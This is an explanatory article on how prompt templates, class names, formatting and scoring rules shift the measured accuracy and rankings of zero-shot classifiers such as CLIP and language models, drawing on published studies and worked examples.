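# Prompt-template sensitivity in zero-shot classifiers and the validity of their evaluation

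## What is a zero-shot classifier, and where does the prompt enter it?

A zero-shot classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts images or texts into categories given only as words, with no training examples for the task. To build an ordinary image classifier that tells cats from lynxes, an engineer needs labeled photographs of each animal. A zero-shot classifier needs the two names and, usually, a sentence to put them in, such as "a photo of a {class}.", where each name in turn replaces {class}. The fixed text around the name is the template, and the whole text that goes into the model is the prompt.

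Evaluators test zero-shot classifiers much as they test any other classifier, by running the model on examples with known answers and reporting the share it gets right. Changing the template can change individual answers, the total score, and which of two models scores higher, even when the inputs and categories stay the same. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. It matters to anyone who takes a published figure for accuracy, or for how differently a model treats social groups, as a fact about the model.

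In computer vision, "zero-shot" usually meant recognising kinds of object that were absent from training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) widened the term to cover whole datasets that were new to the model. Success still depends mostly on whether the training data contained the categories, so Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, doubt that the name still fits. The term now means only that the evaluator supplies no labelled examples.

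### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), built by Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a text encoder turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. The researchers trained both networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raised the similarity between each image and its own text and lowered the image's similarity to the other texts. Models trained to contrast right and wrong pairings in this way are called contrastive models.

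Classification reuses the matching skill. The evaluator writes one sentence per class by putting each class name into the template, and the text encoder embeds the sentences. The image encoder embeds the picture. For each class, the program then computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. It divides each similarity by a small number, the temperature, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities that sum to one. For an image *x* and *K* classes, the probability of class *k* is

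$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\, g(T(c_k)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(\cos(f(x),\, g(T(c_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

Here *f* is the image encoder, *g* the text encoder, *c<sub>k</sub>* the name of class *k*, *T* the template and *τ* the temperature. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. The template is part of the text encoder's input for every class.

Radford and colleagues also interpret the formula as a linear classifier, which multiplies an image's features by a list of weights for each class and picks the class with the largest result. A conventional linear classifier learns these weights from labelled examples. In CLIP, the weights for each class are the embedding of the class sentence, scaled to length one. They therefore describe the text encoder as a hypernetwork, meaning a network whose output is the weights of another model. Editing the template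 replaces the classifier, because it gives every class new weights while leaving the image features unchanged.

An invented example in two dimensions makes the effect visible. Suppose that an embedding is just a direction on a sheet of paper, and that a photograph of a cat lies at 30 degrees. Two templates place the class sentences differently:

| | "cat" sentence | "lynx" sentence | Cosine with cat | Cosine with lynx | Answer at *τ* = 0.01 |
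|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 10° | 45° | 0.940 | 0.966 | lynx, about 93% |
| Template B | 22° | 50° | 0.990 | 0.940 | cat, about 99% |

Changing the template moves the border between the classes but leaves the photograph where it was. The border lies halfway between the two sentences, at 27.5 degrees under template A and at 36 degrees under template B. Any image between those two angles changes its label with the template, while an image at 5 or 60 degrees keeps it. A change of template therefore affects the cases near a border, and its effect on the total score depends on how many test images lie there.

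The percentages are somewhat suspect because they depend on the temperature. Dividing by the temperature never changes which class scores highest, but a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores. At a temperature of 1, template A would give lynx only 50.7%. Radford and colleagues learned the temperature during training and capped the scaling factor at 100, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.01. At that cap, a cosine gap of 0.026 gives the higher-scoring class about 93%. The model in the example is therefore confident under both templates, even though its answers are opposite. In practice, evaluators choose templates that raise accuracy, as CLIP's developers did, and often average over several.

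### How a language model classifies a text

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. It has no separate encoder for labels. To classify a film review, the evaluator puts the review into a prompt, perhaps with an instruction and the permitted labels, and must then decide how to get a label from the model's output.

One way is to compare label probabilities. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, describe the simplest version: look at the distribution after the last token of the prompt, compare the entries for "positive" and "negative", and take the higher. A label of several tokens needs a sum. If the prompt is *x* and the label *y* consists of the tokens *y*<sub>0</sub> to *y*<sub>*m*−1</sub>, then

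$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

and the answer is the label with the highest total. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, who maintain a widely used evaluation library, warn that this sum tends to favour short labels, because each further token adds another negative number. Suppose, for a news item, that "sports" is one token with a log-probability of −2, and that "science and technology" is three tokens at −1 each. The raw totals are −2 and −3, and "sports" wins. Divided by length they are −2 and −1, and "science and technology" wins. Biderman and colleagues list division by tokens, division by bytes, and subtraction of the label's log-probability without the input. These corrections need not agree.

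Pecher and colleagues stress another weakness of label probabilities, which is that the comparison ignores how large they are. If "positive" gets 0.0004 and "negative" gets 0.0003, the review counts as positive, even though the model gave almost all of its probability to words that are not labels.

The alternative is to let the model write an answer and then interpret the text. Pecher and colleagues search the output for the permitted labels and accept it only if exactly one occurs, so the reply "negative, although the ending is positive" gets no label and counts as an error. A more lenient method uses a second language model as a judge. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches the answer in meaning. This method runs into what Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem,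 which is that the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models under evaluation.

Convention and access often determine which scoring method is used. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), probability scoring is more common for models that have only been pretrained, and exact matching of a written answer is standard for models trained further as assistants. Many commercial services do not reveal token probabilities, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of higher-level mathematics questions, ranks answers by log-likelihood for open-weight models and uses written answers for closed ones. A difference between an open and a closed model in such a comparison can come partly from the scoring method.

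Generative vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text, so the evaluator reads their answers in the same ways as a language model's. The cosine formula does not apply to them.

### Five choices behind one score

"The prompt" is a convenient word for several decisions, and studies of prompt sensitivity do not all vary the same ones.

| Choice | Example with CLIP | Example with a language model |
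|---|---|---|
| Template | "a photo of a {class}." or "a picture of a {class}." | "Determine the sentiment." or "What does the reviewer think?" |
| Class names | "cash machine" or "ATM" | "positive" or "good" |
| Label set | cat and lynx, or cat, lynx and bobcat | two sentiments, or two and "neutral" |
| Formatting | with or without the full stop | "Answer: " or "ANSWER - " |
| Scoring rule | highest similarity | highest label probability, text matching or a judge's verdict |

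Class names can be changed separately from the template. Bordes and colleagues cite work in which replacing names such as "cash machine" with their most frequent synonyms improved accuracy regardless of the template.

Adding a label has different effects in the two kinds of model. In CLIP, each class sentence has its own embedding, so a new label can become the top prediction for some images but cannot change the order of the existing labels. If "bobcat" were at 32 degrees in the example above, it would score higher than both "cat" and "lynx", whose cosines would stay the same. When a language model's prompt lists the labels, adding one changes the model's input, so the probabilities of the existing labels can change too.

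Formatting changes leave every word in place. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, break a format down into descriptors such as "Passage", the separator after each descriptor, letter case, and the spacing between fields. They vary the last three and keep the descriptors' wording, which makes it hard to argue that the meaning has changed. Capitals make no difference to CLIP because its text encoder works on lower-cased text, though punctuation can.

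The scoring rule is a separate choice, as *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows. They gave four language models the same questions about irony, metaphor and other non-literal speech, and determined the answers in five ways: free writing, the probability of the full answer, the probability of its label, a rating scale, and the similarity of embeddings. The probability of the label gave the best results for three of the models, and free writing did slightly better for the fourth. The experiment used only one set of 20 to 40 items per phenomenon, and the models are old. But it shows that two laboratories could agree on what a model had computed and still report different accuracies on the same questions, because they used different scoring rules.

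Hua and colleagues, by contrast, use twelve templates that vary the wording of the instruction, the format of the options and the way of requesting a reply together. Their figures and those of Sclar and colleagues are both called prompt sensitivity, but they measure the effects of different changes.

### Measuring the variation

The simplest measure is the spread, which Sclar and colleagues define as the best score minus the worst over a set of prompts. It is easy to understand, but it depends on only two prompts. Adding prompts can widen the spread but never narrow it, so the spread over ten prompts is a lower bound on the spread over all plausible prompts. The standard deviation over prompts, which Hua and colleagues use, depends on every score. A model that scores 80% under eleven prompts and 50% under a twelfth has a spread of 30 points and a standard deviation of 8.3. If it scores 80%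 under six prompts and 50% under the other six, the spread is still 30, but the standard deviation is 15. The second model is much riskier for a user with one arbitrary prompt.

Both measures concern one model at a time. For comparisons, Hua and colleagues rank several models under each prompt and compute Spearman's rank correlation for each pair of prompts:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \cdots + d_K^2)}{K^3 - K}$$

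*K* is now the number of models, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is how many places model *k* moves between the two prompts. A value of 1 means the models rank in the same order under both prompts, and −1 means the order is reversed. If the top two of four models swap places and the other two keep theirs, the correlation is 0.8. The average correlation over all pairs of prompts summarises how stable the ranking is.

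A low correlation reflects rank reversals, in which model A beats model B under one prompt and loses to it under another. Close scores reverse easily by chance, so Sclar and colleagues require a minimum margin in both directions, for example two accuracy points. Large spread and rank reversal can each occur without the other. If a clumsy prompt lowers every model's accuracy by ten points, the spread is large but the order stays the same. Two models that stay within one point of each other may change places with every change of prompt, even though each has a negligible spread.

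### Reliability and construct validity

Evaluators have borrowed two concepts from psychologists, who often measure things they cannot see. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement repeats when irrelevant conditions change. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a person's height, which a ruler fixed to a wall measures more consistently than a tape that somebody holds more or less straight. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the property people say it measures. *Reliability and Validity of Measurement*, a chapter of an open psychology textbook, gives the example of a researcher who measures self-esteem by the length of the index finger, which would give the same result every week but has nothing to do with self-esteem.

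Accuracy on a test set is a simple count of correct answers, but people usually use it to support wider claims, for instance that a model can recognise animals or understand sentiment. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes such a capability as a construct, which nobody can measure directly as they can height. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching of answers, and that 21.1% required a structured format such as JSON, which can be hard for a model to produce. A low score on such a test may reflect poor formatting more than poor knowledge.

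The prompt first matters for reliability. van der Wal and colleagues suggest treating differently worded instructions for the same test items as parallel forms of one test, like two versions of an exam that should give a student the same mark. Repeating one prompt can't show whether wording affects the score, because CLIP with a fixed template returns the same score every time. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) makes two general points about measurement that also apply here. Poor reliability makes validity hard to assess, and a measure can appear unreliable because the thing being measured has changed. A prompt that omits the permitted labels may set a different task from one that lists them, in which case the gap between their scores isn't simply measurement error. Evaluators therefore have to judge which rewordings preserve the task before treating variation among them as evidence that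 the test is unreliable.

A published accuracy comes from one setting of all five choices, but tables usually list it with only the model's name. If the accuracy holds steady across prompts that set the same task, a reader can fairly credit it to the model; otherwise, the evaluators measured the model and the prompt together.

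## How much does the template change the accuracy of image classifiers such as CLIP?

The template's effect depends mostly on the dataset. On ImageNet, the field's standard test with photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, switching from one plausible template to another usually changes a contrastive model's accuracy by one to three points. On satellite images, it can change accuracy by about ten points. In a 2026 comparison of three models on 16 datasets, changing the templates for only three of the datasets moved the worst model to first place.

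### The gains in the original CLIP paper

Testing CLIP in 2021, Radford and colleagues found that the makers of most image datasets had given little thought to class names. The datasets stored categories as numbers, with the names in a separate file, and many names were ambiguous. ImageNet uses "crane" for both a bird and a construction machine. In the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, "boxer" means a breed of dog, but a text encoder given only this word could just as well place it near athletes.

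A template can clarify an ambiguous class name such as "boxer", which can mean a dog or an athlete. For the Oxford-IIIT Pets dataset, Radford and colleagues used "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet." Templates don't help with "crane" in ImageNet, where the bird and the machine share the name, because every template yields the same sentence, and so the same embedding, for both classes. Separating them requires renaming at least one class.

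Captions in CLIP's training data were rarely single words, so its developers adopted "A photo of a {label}." as the default template. It raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over bare class names. Averaging the embeddings from 80 templates, known as prompt ensembling, added another 3.5 points, most of the combined gain of almost five.

Templates and ensembles together also raised accuracy by almost five points on average across 36 datasets. Radford and colleagues compare this gain with the gain from using four times as much computing power with bare class names. They tailored many of the templates to the dataset. For food and aircraft, they named the category, as they had for pets. For images of text, they put quotation marks around the words to recognise. For satellite images, they used variants of "a satellite photo of a {label}."

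Very small edits could also change accuracy. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* that inserting "a" before the class name raised CLIP's accuracy on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, by more than five points. They were proposing to replace handwritten templates with learned ones, so they had a reason to pick striking examples. Later, broader measurements show the same sensitivity to articles like "a" on Caltech101, but not on most other datasets.

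### Where the effect is small and where it is large

Two studies from 2025 use the same eleven datasets. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) compares CLIP's results with bare class names and with the names in a template. *Modeling Variants of Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues) compares templates with one another. For the second study, GPT-4 wrote 1,000 templates that varied in articles, synonyms for "photo", sentence length, grammatical person, tense and emotional tone. After manual filtering and some additions, 733 templates became the dataset of the study's RobustPrompt benchmark.

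For each kind of variation, Li and colleagues sort the templates into groups, such as short and long ones, and compute a relative gap:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{S_{\text{best}} - \bar{S}_{\text{others}}}{S_{\text{best}}} \times 100\%$$

Here *S*<sub>best</sub> is the accuracy of the best group, and the other term is the mean accuracy of the remaining groups. If long templates score 50% and short ones 40%, the gap is 20%, although the difference is ten percentage points. The last column of the table gives the average gap over the six kinds of variation, so its figures are relative percentages, not percentage points.

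| Dataset | Images | Bare names | With template | Change in points | Average relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | objects | 64.08 | 66.68 | +2.60 | 2.3% |
| Caltech101 | objects | 87.22 | 93.38 | +6.16 | 2.7% |
| SUN397 | scenes | 60.81 | 62.49 | +1.68 | 2.4% |
| UCF101 | human actions | 63.83 | 65.15 | +1.32 | 2.5% |
| Food101 | dishes | 83.94 | 85.27 | +1.33 | 2.6% |
| Stanford Cars | car models | 63.67 | 65.40 | +1.73 | 2.8% |
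| Oxford Pets | breeds | 81.92 | 88.36 | +6.44 | 3.0% |
| Flowers102 | flower species | 64.67 | 67.35 | +2.68 | 4.5% |
| FGVC Aircraft | aircraft models | 20.97 | 23.25 | +2.28 | 4.6% |
| DTD | textures | 45.80 | 44.32 | −1.48 | 4.5% |
| EuroSAT | satellite images | 46.38 | 42.38 | −4.00 | 13.6% |

A template raises accuracy by 1.3 to 2.7 points on seven of the eleven datasets, and by more than six points on Pets and Caltech101. It lowers accuracy on textures and satellite images, although Zhang and colleagues write in their text that accuracy improves on all eleven.

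EuroSAT is by far the least stable dataset. Accuracy with long and short templates differs by 25.2% of the better score, which would be ten points if the better score were 40%. Templates with "photo" and those with its synonyms differ by 22.7%. EuroSAT has only ten classes, so a template that leads the classifier to misclassify a single class can cause errors on roughly a tenth of the images. On ImageNet, no kind of variation produces a gap above 4.2%, and the gap from sentence length is less than 1%.

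Some of this variation has causes other than wording. Longer templates often carry more information, such as "a type of flower", and the templates for emotional tone include "Soft {} texture." and "Harsh {} texture.", which describe different surfaces. Some groups are also small. Only 24 of the 733 templates vary person or tense, so the gap of 17.6% between tenses on EuroSAT may depend on a few odd sentences. Articles, which are a cleaner test of wording, matter most on EuroSAT (6.8%) and Caltech101 (6.2%), and account for about 1% or less on aircraft, cars, food and scenes.

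A template can change many individual answers while changing overall accuracy only slightly. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP classified 4.8% of ImageNet images correctly with bare class names but wrongly with a template. Since accuracy still rose by 2.6 points, another 7.4% must have gone from wrong to right, so the template changed the correctness of about one image in eight. On EuroSAT, 9.8% of the images went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. The effect on particular classes can therefore be large even when overall accuracy barely changes.

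### Class names and templates measured separately

Comparisons of bare class names with a polished prompt often change the class names as well as the template. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) varied the names and the template separately on ImageNet. They mainly studied SigLIP 2, a contrastive model from 2025, and compared it with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. They used three lists of class names: OpenAI's cleaned-up list, a later revision of that list, and the original names from WordNet, the lexical database behind ImageNet's categories.

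| Class names | Template | SigLIP 2 accuracy | Lead over OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | none | 81.08 | +0.13 |
| OpenAI | none | 83.48 | +0.53 |
| Revised | none | 83.38 | +0.34 |
| Revised | "itap of a {class}" | 84.53 | +0.58 |
| Revised | "a bad photo of the {class}" | 83.97 | +0.70 |
| Revised | "a photo of the large {class}" | 82.32 | −0.84 |
| Revised | "a photo of the small {class}" | 81.75 | −1.40 |
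| Revised | "art of the {class}" | 81.35 | +0.19 |
| Revised | "a {class} in a video game" | 80.01 | −2.71 |
| Revised | "a origami {class}" | 79.94 | −0.42 |
| Revised | average of the seven templates | 85.03 | +0.49 |

Without a template, replacing the WordNet names with OpenAI's raises accuracy by 2.4 points. With the names fixed, accuracy varies by 4.6 points across the seven templates. Some of these templates mention origami or video games, which few ImageNet photographs show. If we keep only bare names and the templates that could describe an ordinary photograph (including "itap", internet shorthand for "I took a picture"), the range falls to 2.8 points. On ImageNet, the choice of name list therefore matters about as much as the choice among plausible templates.

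Switching from bare WordNet names to OpenAI's names with the averaged templates raises SigLIP 2's accuracy by 3.9 points, 2.4 from the names and 1.5 from the templates. The same switch raises the original CLIP's accuracy by 7.2 points, and that of the newer models in the study by 2.8 to 4.3. This suggests that the newer models depend less on a well-made prompt, though they also start from higher scores and have less room to improve.

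Better class names can correct some of CLIP's errors. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) traced many of CLIP's ImageNet errors to names that were too narrow, too broad or inconsistent. CLIP labelled some "tusker" images as "Asian elephant", a name that contains the word "elephant". It also classified most "balloon" images as airships, and renaming the class "hot-air balloon" often corrected this. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) adds the example of "sorrel", which refers to a colour of horse in ImageNet but usually to a plant in ordinary English. Renaming one class can also improve results for a similar class. When "coffee maker" was renamed "coffeepot", results improved for "espresso machine", whose own name stayed the same.

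*The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that frequent synonyms improve accuracy even when the prompts are rich class descriptions written by a language model.

A higher score does not always mean better recognition, because a prompt can score well by fitting a mistake in the dataset. *Flaws of ImageNet* reports that OpenCLIP gets 100% of the "canoe" images right if the prompt calls the class "kayak". Volkov and colleagues explain that the validation images for "canoe" show only kayaks. They also found that the origami template scored 84% on "polecat", a relative of the weasel, and the next-best template 52%, although ImageNet has no pictures of origami polecats. Only 32% of the images in that class have the correct label.

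### When a new template changes the ranking

The last column of the SigLIP 2 table shows that changing the template can reverse a narrow lead. SigLIP 2 beats OpenCLIP with three of the seven templates, by at most 0.70 points, and loses with the other four, by up to 2.71 points. With 50,000 validation images, the standard error of an accuracy near 84% is about 0.16 points, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the reversal. The reversal would still fail the two-point test of Sclar and colleagues, because SigLIP 2 never leads by that much.

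Volkov and colleagues repeated the comparison on a cleaner subset, the roughly 73% of images whose labels the annotators agreed on. OpenCLIP scores higher on this subset with every template and every list of names, by 0.2 to 3.8 points. The template therefore changes which of these two models scores higher on the full validation set, but not on the cleaner subset.

The ranking of the study's seven model set-ups is fairly stable. A smaller version of SigLIP 2 comes fifth with bare WordNet names, behind two configurations of the RADIOv2.5 model, and third with OpenAI's names and averaged templates, ahead of both. The other four set-ups keep their places, and Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders is 0.89.

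*Hyper3-CLIP* (Mahmood, Rueda-Toicen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger reversal. The paper compares its model, also called Hyper3-CLIP, with two earlier models, HyCoCLIP and UNCHA, on 16 datasets, using accuracy averaged over classes. All three models place their embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits hierarchies of concepts. For three of the datasets, the prompts inherited from earlier work were terse: "food : {}." for Food-101, "flowers : {}." for Flowers102, and "bird pics : {}." and similar prompts for the bird dataset CUB. The paper scores every model with these prompts and again with "a photo of a {}.", leaving the prompts for the other 13 datasets unchanged.

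| Model | Three datasets, inherited prompts | Three datasets, photo prompt | All 16, inherited prompts | All 16, photo prompt on three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyCoCLIP | 33.09 | 35.90 | 44.82 | 45.33 |
| UNCHA | 33.90 | 37.86 | 46.69 | 47.41 |
| Hyper3-CLIP | 3.26 | 42.11 | 40.55 | 47.84 |

On the 16-dataset average, Hyper3-CLIP ranks last with the inherited prompts and first with the photo prompt, while UNCHA stays ahead of HyCoCLIP with both. Hyper3-CLIP goes from 4.3 points behind HyCoCLIP to 2.5 points ahead, which passes the two-point test. It goes from 6.1 points behind UNCHA to only 0.4 points ahead, which does not pass. On the three affected datasets alone, Hyper3-CLIP passes the test against both models.

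Hyper3-CLIP has some ability to recognise food, birds and flowers, since it reaches 42% after a change of template. Its 3.26% with the inherited prompts, which is close to guessing, therefore mainly reflects how badly it handles terse strings. However, its lead over UNCHA is weak evidence that it is the better model. The lead is 0.43 points averaged over 16 datasets. A gain of 6.9 points on a single dataset would produce a lead that large, and another template could easily change one dataset's score by that much. Mahmood and colleagues use the photo prompt for their headline result but publish both sets of scores, so readers can see how much the claim depends on this choice.

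All three models received identical prompts in each condition. This is common practice. For example, *Clipstral* (2026) evaluates all its models with the same prompt ensembles. Sharing prompts prevents researchers from giving their own model a better one, but it doesn't make the comparison neutral, because the shared prompt may suit one model much better than another.

### Findings that hold under several templates

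Some conclusions about CLIP barely depend on the template. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, asked how accuracy on a concept depends on how often it occurs in the training data. They counted 4,029 concepts in several large collections of images and captions, and tested CLIP models trained on four of these collections on 17 classification datasets. Accuracy followed a log-linear trend:

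$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

where *n* is the number of training examples that contain the concept. Each tenfold increase in *n* adds about the same number of points, *b*. The main results used bare class names. When the researchers repeated the analysis with "A photo of a {classname}" and with CLIP's 80 templates, the trend held in both cases.

This is good evidence that the trend is not an artefact of one prompt, but it doesn't show that templates leave accuracy unchanged. A template that raised accuracy on every concept by two points would increase *a* without changing *b*, and one that helped rare concepts more could still leave a clear upward trend. The plotted accuracies are also averages over many concepts of similar frequency, so unusual results for individual class names tend to cancel out.

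*When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (Sato, Kiyama and colleagues, 2026) similarly checks whether its findings depend on the template. CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings form separate clusters, and several methods try to move them closer together. The paper reports that when such a correction lowers accuracy, the model's predictions also become concentrated in a few classes. For the simplest method, the average rank correlation between accuracy and this concentration was −0.92 with templates tailored to each dataset and −0.89 with one generic template. For a second method, it was −0.49 and −0.50. Every correlation kept its sign, but the template changed for only five of the ten datasets, because the other five already used the generic one.

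*DEFTS* (2026) compared bare class names, a fixed template and handcrafted templates, and found that better templates steadily raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. It also tested a second classifier, which projected the image embeddings into the space spanned by the text embeddings and assigned each image to the class with the nearest average image embedding. This classifier's accuracy depended much less on the template. The better templates had therefore mainly improved the positions of the class sentences' embeddings, and had done little to make the classes easier to separate in that space.

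One template is therefore enough to show a broad trend over many concepts, or to compare models that are far apart in accuracy. SigLIP 2 scores 79.9% with its worst template, which is still above the original CLIP's 77.0% with averaged templates. For closer models, what matters is how much the template changes the difference between them. Over the seven templates, SigLIP 2's accuracy varies by 4.6 points and its difference from OpenCLIP varies by 3.4. A one-point lead on ImageNet under one template therefore doesn't establish which model is better. On satellite images, or for models trained on unusual captions, even a ten-point lead should be checked with a second template, since the difference between Hyper3-CLIP and UNCHA changed by 35 points on the three datasets where the prompt changed.

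## How much do wording and format change language-model scores?

For the open language models of 2023, changing only the punctuation, spacing or capitals of a prompt typically moved accuracy on a classification task by seven or eight points, and by 76 in the worst case. The leading models of 2025 are usually much less sensitive to wording and format. Format changes moved their scores by three to five points on average in one test, and changes to the instructions moved them by less than one point in another. Typing errors still lowered their scores by six to nine points.

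Much of this evidence comes from few-shot prompts, which contain a few solved examples of the task, so it may not fully apply to zero-shot classifiers.

### The search for the best and the worst format

Sclar and colleagues generated their formats with a grammar, a set of rules that varies the separators, spacing, capitals and numbering of options, which may be (A), (B) or [I], [II]. Other rules keep the formats natural. For example, if two fields had the same separator in the original prompt, both separators have to change together.

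Running every format on every test item would cost too much. The researchers' tool, FormatSpread, therefore treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to play. Each format is a machine, and each correct answer is a win. For every format *i*, the program counts the answers so far, *N<sub>i</sub>*, and the correct ones, *S<sub>i</sub>*. In each round, it draws a plausible accuracy for every format at random from a beta distribution:

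$$\theta_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\; \beta_i + N_i - S_i)$$

Here *α<sub>i</sub>* and *β<sub>i</sub>* express what the researchers expected before the test. The program runs the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, updates the counts and repeats the process, a method called Thompson sampling. Suppose format A has 14 correct answers out of 20 and format B has 9, and the researchers had no prior expectations. A usually gets the higher draw, but B gets it in roughly one round in twenty, so B is still tested and its estimate can rise if its low score was due to chance. Halfway through its budget, the program switches to searching for the worst format, reusing the answers it already has.

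Sclar and colleagues ran the search on 53 tasks, 34 of them classification and 19 multiple choice, with ten random formats per task. Every prompt for a task contained one or five solved examples, kept the same and in the same order across formats. The median spread was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every test of the LLaMA-2 models. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions) did not remove the effect.

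The largest spread, 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, is about ten times the median of 7.5, so evaluators shouldn't treat it as typical. The median is a lower bound because it comes from only ten formats per task. GPT-3.5, the only commercial model in the study, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 over 320 formats. Since testing more formats tends to widen the spread, GPT-3.5 was somewhat steadier than comparing the two medians suggests. The figures for the open models come from label probabilities, and matching their written answers gave even larger spreads.

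Format also affected comparisons between models. Using their two-point test, Sclar and colleagues calculated the probability that two models would swap ranks when the format changed. For LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, it was 0.141, or about one in seven. In 76% of these reversals, both models' leads were statistically significant on 1,000 test items, so sampling noise can't explain most of them. The probability was 0.140 for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, which are similar in size but come from different developers.

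### Rewording the instruction

The grammar does not change the words of a prompt, but two people describing the same task will rarely choose the same words. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with paraphrased instructions, collecting about 6.5 million model answers. For 25 of the tasks, they had GPT-3.5 write several thousand paraphrases, checked them by hand, and kept 84% to 90%, or about 200 per task. People wrote the paraphrases for the other 14. The prompts had no solved examples, though those for one group of tasks showed the format of an answer.

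Small edits could have large and opposite effects on different models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 28% on average, but raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46%.

Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's *W* to measure how well the model rankings agreed across instructions. *W* is 1 if every instruction puts the models in the same order and approaches 0 if the orders are unrelated. With hundreds of instructions, it almost equals the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of instructions. *W* was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple word tasks, such as writing a word without the letter "l", and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder classification and multiple-choice tasks. The rankings were much more stable on the tasks that most resemble ordinary classification, although the harder tasks also involved fewer models.

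The same study also found that on 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of instructions ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because 200 instructions make 19,900 pairs and a single such pair is enough for a task to count. Each instruction was also run on only 100 items, where an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of five points, so models with similar scores will sometimes change places by chance. Chance does not explain all of the variation, however, since a statistical test showed real differences between instructions on 21 of the 25 tasks.

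Mizrahi and colleagues propose different summaries for different users. A company that will tune its prompt for one product needs the best score over all instructions. A developer whose users write their own prompts needs the average. A third measure combines the two, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{combined} = \text{best} \times \big(1 - (\text{best} - \text{average})\big)$$

A model that scores 0.90 with its best instruction and 0.60 on average has a combined score of 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. A model with a best score of 0.80 and an average of 0.75 has a combined score of 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The first model has the higher best score, but the second has the higher average and combined scores. Similarly, on the word tasks, models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5 with their best instructions but scored lower on average.

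Luck inflates the best score among many instructions. If 200 instructions all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each is tested on its own random set of 100 items, the best will score about 64%. The average score will stay close to 50%.

### Why no template is best for every model

If one template suited all models, evaluators could find it once and share it. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) looked for such templates using 21 models and four classification datasets. They built each template from four parts: the text around the input, the text around the label, the separator between the two, and the separator between examples. This gave 216 templates for film reviews and 168 for each of the other datasets.

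Even large models varied considerably. With four solved examples, Llama 2 70B averaged 92% on the film reviews, with a standard deviation of nine percentage points over 30 runs. Some of that variation came from the examples, since the runs used three different sets. In one illustration, Llama 2 70B beat Falcon 40B by 76% to 73% with one template and lost by 72% to 79% with another.

Voronov and colleagues counted a good template as transferring if it ranked among the top ten of 30 in both set-ups. The tenth-best template still reached 90% of the best one's score on average. Even by this generous standard, good templates did not transfer consistently between models, including models from the same family, or between sets of examples or scoring methods. They also found no wording or separator that they could safely exclude, and parts that usually did badly sometimes combined into an excellent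 template.

As with CLIP, a shared template may favour one model over another. Voronov and colleagues suggest a prompt ensemble that averages a model's predictions over several templates.

### Format changes in newer models

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a few-shot prompt, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects, the spread in scores was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers could make any of these models rank first by choosing the separator. For GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, the spread was 45.6 points.

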